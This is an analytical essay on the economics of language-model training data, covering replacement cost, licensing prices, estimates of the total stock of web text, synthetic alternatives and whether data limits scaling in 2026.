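Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of training 64 language models, released between 2016 and 2024, with the cost of paying people to write the training text from scratch. They took the training costs from earlier estimates that cover hardware, energy and, for a few models, staff. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, and deliberately kept both figures low. At those rates, a writer would finish a 70,000-word novel in 39 hours, with no time allowed for thinking, and earn $150.

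Even so, they found that the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and, well above their general range, 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Their assumptions imply a replacement cost of about $1,600 per million tokens:

> 30 words × 60 minutes = 1,800 words an hour
>
> $3.85 ÷ 1,800 = $0.0021 per word
>
> $0.0021 × 750,000 words ≈ $1,600 per million tokens

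Kandpal and Raffel count "word units" and don't state how many tokens make up a word, but they seem to have treated each token as a word. On that basis, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would cost $31.7 billion to write, about 5,900 times the $5.328 million that DeepSeek reported for the main stage of training. At three-quarters of a word per token, the text would cost $23.7 billion, about 4,500 times the training cost. The match between the first ratio and theirs doesn't prove that they counted this way, because their estimate of DeepSeek's training cost may differ from DeepSeek's own. Their conclusion holds with either ratio.

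The assumed cost of writing a token is the same for every model, so the ratio depends mostly on the developer's training cost per token. At one word per token, GPT-4's ratio implies a training cost of about $7 per million tokens, compared with $0.36 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is high because its training was cheap, and is not evidence of the quality of its text.

Defined.ai's rate of $750 is less than half the replacement cost, so buyers can license existing text for less than they would pay someone to type it at the minimum wage. HarperCollins's price is about 31 times the replacement cost, but nobody could write a publishable nonfiction book in 39 hours, so the comparison doesn't show that Microsoft overpaid. Kandpal and Raffel mention that the 15th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing. At the 40 million words they assume, that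 is $0.80 per word, or $600,000 per million tokens, 12 times HarperCollins's price.

A publisher that licenses its archive has already paid for the writing, and another copy costs it almost nothing, so it may accept any fee that exceeds the sales it expects to lose. The buyer considers how much the text would improve its model and whether something free would do nearly as well. Replacement cost is mainly a ceiling on the market price, because a developer that could commission equally useful text for less would have no reason to buy the licence.

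Kandpal and Raffel use replacement cost to argue about what developers owe. They acknowledge the objection that people also learn from free material, such as blog posts, without paying what it cost to create. Paying replacement cost also might not be feasible. It would exceed 10% of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies they examined, and all of annual revenue for three. They suggest royalties instead, which would spread the payments over time.

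### Commissioned data

Developers pay people to produce new training data, mostly for the later stages of training, when models learn from worked examples and from problems whose answers a program can check. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training that year's top models.

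They also examine two models in detail. SkyRL-SQL, which writes database queries, needed $360 of computing and 600 expert annotations that they value at $60,000. MiniMax-M1 needed about $500,000 of computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and some 140,000 examples, which would have cost $14 million if people had written them for $100 each. The $100 is their assumption, but they point out that even at $10 each, the data would cost more than the computing. If a $100 example contains 1,000 tokens, it costs $100,000 per million tokens, twice HarperCollins's price.

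The overall ratio of 3.1 is less convincing. Zhu and Kang compare the labelling companies' entire revenue with the cost of only the final training runs of a few released models, leaving out failed runs, experiments and the computing needed to serve users. They also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The factor of 88 can hardly describe total spending, because Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, and the whole industry would have had to earn very little in 2023. Zhu and Kang say the figure mostly reflects the growth of one start-up, Mercor, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

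### Total spending

In *A Stargate for Data*, Will Depue estimates spending on outside data suppliers at roughly $7 billion a year, not counting the labs' own efforts. He expects this spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, because free text is running out and developers will have to spend a large fraction of their computing budgets on data.

Licences are a much smaller expense. Media and the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking* estimates that AI companies paid about $816 million for content in 2024, including images. Kelly, its author, had fee estimates for only 16 of the 34 deals he knew of. Those averaged $24 million a year, or $384 million in all, and he assumed the other 18 averaged the same. He thinks the average may be too high because the first sellers were large, but his list leaves out private deals.

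| Spending | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Content licences, known deals, 2024 | $0.8 billion |
| Outside data suppliers, Depue's estimate | $7 billion |
| Anthropic's computing, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $40 billion |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in that quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Kelly's estimate for the entire industry is about 2% of what Anthropic alone would spend in a year at that rate. Licence payments have probably grown since 2024, but they would have to be many times larger to rival spending on computing.

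Text that costs 900 times as much as the computing for one pass can still be a small part of spending, partly because developers license very little of what they train on. The Reddit text in Dolma, about 80 billion tokens, would make up 0.24% of the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. Spread over all 33 trillion, Google's $60 million a year comes to $1.82 per million tokens.

That is still about three times the estimated computing cost of training V4-Pro, so whether a licence is affordable also depends on the size of the company. A large lab uses most of its computing for experiments and answering users' questions, and little for any one training run. At Anthropic's current rate of spending, $60 million buys about 13 hours of computing. The same licence would be very expensive for a developer that spent only $18 million on its main training run.

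Licences would be a major cost even for the largest labs if they had to license all their text. At $750 per million tokens, a corpus of 33 trillion tokens would cost about $25 billion, more than half of Anthropic's annual spending on computing.

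## What buying the whole stock would cost, and whether data limits scaling

V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are only part of the text that people have put online. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the total. It puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The effective stock is the amount of human-written public text good enough to train on, scaled up because developers can train on it more than once.

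The technical paper of the same name, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) have since revised, shows the calculation. It starts from Google's index of roughly 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. Those numbers multiply to about 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each gives 510 trillion. After removing duplicates, developers can train on 10 to 40% of web text without much loss of performance. Reusing that text is worth about as much as having three to five times more of it. With middle values for both adjustments:

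> 510 trillion × 20% × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The paper's charts also show about 400 trillion. The difference from 300 trillion is small compared with the confidence interval.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated when developers would use this whole stock by projecting the size of the largest training datasets, which held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. They gave an 80% chance that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The date is earlier if developers "overtrain", or train a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run. With five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, the stock lasts until 2027. On the historical trend, the largest datasets would hold about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. DeepSeek's 33 trillion is well below that, but the leading American labs don't publish their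 figures.

In 2022 Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than books and papers, and that models can learn from several passes through the same text. Epoch AI moved its forecast to four years later because developers had learned to use text better, rather than because they had found more. It doesn't appear to have revised the estimate since. Its *AI in 2030* concludes that finding enough data for the largest training runs of 2030 may be challenging, but that synthetic and multimodal data (such as images and video) should make it possible.

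### The price of all of it

The table multiplies these quantities by Defined.ai's rate and by HarperCollins's price.

| Text | At $750 per million tokens | At $50,000 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's corpus | $11 billion | $750 billion |
| 100 trillion, the low end of the stock | $75 billion | $5 trillion |
| 300 trillion, the central estimate | $225 billion | $15 trillion |
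| 1,000 trillion, the high end | $750 billion | $50 trillion |

At its current rate, Anthropic would take more than five years to spend $225 billion on computing. But Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and an industry investing that much could conceivably pay $225 billion. Nobody could pay $15 trillion, roughly half the annual output of the United States.

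These totals count reused text several times, though a buyer pays for it once. If reuse multiplies the stock by four, 300 trillion effective tokens come from 75 trillion distinct ones, which would cost $56 billion at the lower price and $3.75 trillion at the higher.

The price of the next trillion tokens also can't be inferred from small deals. Microsoft paid HarperCollins for nonfiction that it had selected, and most web pages are worth much less to a developer. Sellers with a lot of text, such as Reddit, also get less per token. Both are reasons to expect a lower average price for the whole stock. But a developer that needed everyone's permission would have to deal with owners who held out for more. Today it can turn down most sellers and use other text, which a buyer of the entire stock couldn't do. It's unclear which effect would be larger, so the true cost could be well above or below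 the figures in the table.

### Whether licensing can reach that scale

Developers would need to buy the whole stock only if courts or legislatures required a licence for all training text. Sag argues that such a requirement could never work for large language models. *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 (or about 188,000 years at the higher estimate of the newspaper's output, 80 million tokens a year), and even then the text would lack the variety that a general model needs. Few other owners control enough text to be worth negotiating with. Everyone else's works number in the millions or more, and each adds almost nothing to the model by itself, so negotiating a licence would cost more than any sensible payment.

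The music industry partly solves this problem with collective licensing, in which one body sells permission on behalf of many owners. The American society ASCAP keeps its costs down by making no direct deposits under $1 and sending no cheques under $100. It can apply these minimums because it knows which songs people play. Sag points out that nobody can trace how much a given article or post affects a model's answers, so a similar body for text would have to share the money equally among everyone who has written anything online. At Defined.ai's rate, a person would need 1,000 words in the corpus to reach the $1 minimum and 100,000 to receive a cheque, before the body deducted its costs, so most people who have posted a few comments would get nothing.

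Stratton (2025) replies in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that this is the wrong test. A former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, he considers only professional work, not amateur text. The association has about 110 members, and a licence from one publisher could cover more than 100,000 titles. Agreements with fifteen news groups would cover 10 to 13% of the web addresses in three datasets he cites. He also quotes Meta's argument to the US Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable". If Meta is right, a developer doesn't need every publisher to agree, and a single publisher that refuses has little bargaining power.

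Stratton is convincing about the number of contracts. To argue that licensing is affordable, he cites the big technology companies' market values and their own statements, which show that they have the money but not that they would earn back what they spent on the text. The prices implied by disclosed deals support him better. Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used, holds about 190,000 books. Licensing them all at HarperCollins's $5,000 each would cost $950 million, about what Anthropic now spends on computing in nine days. But that would buy only 19 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of V4-Pro's corpus. Professional text is affordable because there is so little of it, so Stratton hasn't answered Sag's argument about the rest of the web.

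### What a price does to a firm that trains models

A price for data could also change how large a model is worth training. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, describe a firm with a monopoly that chooses its model's size and the amount of training text to maximise profit. The model's quality is:

> q = min(a·n^α, b·d^β)

Here *n* is the number of parameters and *d* the number of training tokens. The factors *a* and *b* measure how efficiently the firm's methods use each, and both exponents are about 0.3. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, a bigger model is no better without more text, and more text is no help without a bigger model. A firm that maximises profit therefore keeps the terms equal. Its profit is:

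> profit = t × (ω·f(q) − δt) − (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

The firm sells *t* tokens of output. The first bracket is the price per token, which rises with quality and falls as the firm sells more. The second bracket is the number of operations for training (6*nd*) and for serving customers (2*nt*), and *E* is the number of operations a dollar buys.

When the cost of computing is the firm's only constraint, cheaper computing leads it to train larger models on more text. How its spending changes depends on *f*, which describes how much more customers pay for quality. If *f* is logarithmic, so that each improvement adds less to the price than the last, optimal training spending grows at most in proportion to *E*. If *f* is linear, spending can grow as fast as *E* to the power 1.86.

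The results change when the amount of text has a fixed limit, *D*. If the two exponents are equal, the optimal model size is proportional to *D* and the optimal spending on training is:

> training spending = 6nD ÷ E, which is proportional to D² ÷ E

If a firm is short of data, doubling the available text would quadruple its training spending, while doubling the operations per dollar would halve it. The firm could train the same model for half the money and would have no reason to train a bigger one without more text. So if developers were short of data and maximising profit, they would spend less on training as chips improved, but their spending has grown rapidly.

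Hao and Merrill also conclude that training is growing faster than the logarithmic version can justify, even without a data limit. They compare 5-fold annual growth with a maximum of 4.11-fold. However, the first figure seems to be growth in the number of operations, while the maximum applies to growth in spending. Operations per dollar grow 1.37-fold a year, so spending grows about 3.65-fold, which is within the limit. Their conclusion about a data shortage doesn't depend on this comparison.

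They assume that training data are free, but we can add a price of *v* per token:

> training cost per token = 6n ÷ E + v

At $750 per million tokens and the earlier 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, data and compute costs are equal for a model with 90 trillion active parameters, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion. If a firm had to license everything at that price, data would make up nearly all of the training cost of any model in the foreseeable future, and better chips would hardly reduce that cost. Spreading the licence over six models lowers the threshold only to 15 trillion parameters. The firm would respond by buying less text and training a smaller model. This calculation overstates the harm because Hao and Merrill's formula allows no substitute for new text.

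### What developers can use instead

The cheapest substitute for licensed text is to train again on text the developer already has, which costs only the computing, or around a dollar per million tokens. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), cited by Villalobos and colleagues, estimated that repetition can be worth at most as much as having 3 to 15 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues capped the gain at five times because higher gains require a wasteful number of passes. A developer can also enlarge the model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this adds the equivalent of up to 100 times more computing before progress levels off. Licensors therefore compete with both of these alternatives as well as with other sellers.

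Synthetic text is also cheap and plentiful, but its quality is in doubt. At Lambert's 2024 estimate of $5 to $7.50 per million tokens, 300 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 to $2.25 billion, about 1% of the price of licensing the same number of tokens. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, which is about 49 trillion tokens a year and more than V4-Pro's whole corpus. Villalobos and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024 and found that repeatedly training models on their own output could make that output more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text helped. Synthetic data worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers.

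Developers could in principle commission enough new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If wages totaled $200 billion, the text would cost about $2,100 per million tokens, nearly three times Defined.ai's rate, so commissioning makes sense only for material that developers can't license.

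In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data bought on the same budget. Each example in this kind of data pairs a better answer with a worse one. They estimated that a human example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one costs $0.01 for general helpfulness or $0.02 for summaries. They then trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each type and used another language model to judge the results.

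Synthetic data was at least as good as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which more synthetic examples added little or made the model worse. Human data beat the best synthetic result only at a budget of $13,000, and then only on helpfulness, for two of the three models. It did not beat the best synthetic result on summaries at any budget. Llama 3.1's summaries won at most 72% of comparisons after training on synthetic data and 59% after training on human data. Mixing the two sources generally gave worse results than using the better one alone.

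The early plateau is probably specific to the experiment, since a single small model wrote all the synthetic examples. A stronger generator might raise the plateau. The study also covers only the last stage of training, so it doesn't show whether synthetic text could replace a newspaper archive. But it does suggest that cheap synthetic data limits what a developer will pay for ordinary human examples, and has less effect on the price of data the generator can't produce.

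Another alternative to buying more text is to select free text better. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports training small models on every combination of public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer methods by a factor of 3.7. The makers of the newer datasets collected text more broadly and filtered it better, without licensing it. The largest training runs used only 10¹⁹ operations and the tests were fairly easy, so these factors may be different for leading models.

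### Whether data is the limit in 2026

OpenAI's newer models have kept getting better at predicting text, which we would not expect if a shortage of text were holding developers back. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text before any later training. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also took these results as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

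Progress on ordinary prose could be slower than in this record, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and code is one of the areas where synthetic data works best. The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent rate is partly due to catching up, and the slow years had a cause OpenAI could fix, though better data may have been part of the fix.

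Broader measures of ability have not accelerated in the same way, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Ability can also rise without better pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which depends more on problems and ways of checking answers than on another archive.

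Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. His computing figures suggest that the largest labs are far from using the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run to use all of it at about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, 500 times the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. Under their rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 18 trillion tokens. Overtraining the model with 100 times as many tokens per parameter, for the same number of operations, would raise that to about 180 trillion, still less than the central estimate of the stock.

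Villalobos and colleagues predicted that if data became the bottleneck, labs would spend more on data than on computing. That hasn't happened. Depue estimates that the whole industry spends less than a fifth as much on outside data suppliers as Anthropic alone spends on computing. Most of that data spending probably pays for expert work and training problems, since known licences add up to far less. Any developing shortage is therefore more likely to be in expert work and training problems than in general text.

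Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of training problems would slow rapid AI progress but not stop it. AI systems could design learning methods that need no more examples than a person does, and a method developed on virtual tasks could then work on real ones, as AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go. Nobody has yet invented such a learning method, and until someone does, developers will have to keep paying for problems that their models can't already solve.
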